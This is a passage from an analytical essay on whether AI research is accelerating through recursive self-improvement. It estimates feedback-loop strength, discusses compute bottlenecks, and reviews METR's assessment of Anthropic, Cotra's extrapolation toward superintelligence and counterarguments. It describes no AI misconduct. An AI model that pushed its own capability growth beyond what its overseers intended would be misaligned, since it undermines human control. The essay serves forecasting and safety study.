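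They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling every year, so that in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise AI R&D productivity by roughly 15%.

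The actual productivity gain so far seems to be about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

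By this calculation, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs, much more than the 10% to 20% that Naam's estimate implies. But the inputs are rough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold would be higher than 15%. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models probably contribute more per point.

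A loop could also pass the threshold for some abilities and not for others. AI might become extremely good at the narrow tasks that make AI more efficient, such as optimising code whose speed can be measured, without improving nearly as much at broad tasks such as running a business or judging a scientific theory. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future. The acceleration might eventually spread to broader abilities, for example if a system searching for efficient algorithms found one that learned new subjects from very few examples.

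Even a narrow acceleration can end quickly if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient would make training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it infinitely efficient would only double the overall efficiency.

Computing power could be another bottleneck, since researchers need it to test their ideas. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the contributors to the September paper, tried to estimate how far researchers' work can substitute for experimental computing. They looked at how leading laboratories' use of each had changed as their relative costs changed. In one version of their model the two were good substitutes, so adding many AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power. In another version, which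 assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two were complements, and extra researchers helped much less. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest that companies experiment by giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

This bottleneck is worse for a weak agent working alone, because it needs more attempts to find each improvement and probably has less computing power for those attempts.

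### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence about a working loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and took no payment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

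They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
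| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The result for all developers is lower, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

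METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to reasoning models. People can speed up progress with new training methods, like those behind reasoning models, without any self-improvement by AI.

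Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the statement, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

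Anthropic's published figures on its own work are consistent with a large effect, but they are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025. By May 2026, when Claude wrote most of the code, engineers were merging about eight times as much per day as in 2024. That doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research. If coding and everything else have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas production function, a form economists commonly assume, multiplying only the code by eight multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. This estimate also assumes that the new code is as useful as the old.

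METR's result is consistent with the calculation that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because even a loop that weak can double the rate of progress. If each gain leads to another half as large, as in the earlier example of Dickens and Flynn's loop, the total is twice the first gain. A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would therefore settle at about twice the old pace, close to what METR found. Progress would keep accelerating only if the loop became stronger.

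### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects that it might. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and gets to her estimate in steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
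2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the amount of experimental computing is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months, she guesses, it is about ten times what it would be without AI.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside. If further gains in AI speed researchers up even more, and the acceleration compounds, she says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up, of about 12 times, from the company's internal models.

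The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models included, the first two steps imply that labour has increased only about threefold. The result also depends on how the compute used for experiments has changed, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. If both increased tenfold, the labour would multiply progress by about 3.5 and the computing by about 2.8. After allowing for the growth in computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. AI may still have caused part of the rest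 by making the computers worth buying, but a company can't increase its spending tenfold every year.

We can't tell from one measured doubling in the rate of progress whether the rate will stay at its new level or keep doubling. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate, they will bring 14 years' worth. Ord makes the more general point that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

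The cautious reading of the loop so far seems better supported, since a strength of about one half is enough to explain a doubling. But that strength may change, and at least one careful forecaster has already underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A few more cycles of data on how much each new model speeds up the next would be more informative than any extrapolation from the present rate.

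### The same laboratory with a weaker model

All this evidence comes from a loop with skilled researchers, enormous computing power and AI models that were already strong, so it can't directly show how fast a weak agent would improve without them. But the same laboratory's history gives some idea of how much the model's strength matters.

In February 2025, Anthropic also had expert staff and large data centres, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear effect on how quickly engineers worked. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI made programmers less productive. With a model that scored 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop may have had more than half the strength it needed. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 sped up research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early models that could barely write a coherent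 page.

This is evidence against using the first equation, with a constant r, for weak agents, because in that equation even the weakest agent turns some of its capability into further progress. The feedback from weak models seems to have been close to zero, and to have become substantial only when models could do useful research. An agent below that level might still find small improvements to its scaffold, but it would not necessarily reach the faster part of the curve if given more time. Claude crossed the 16 points in under 20 months because people did most of the work of improving it.
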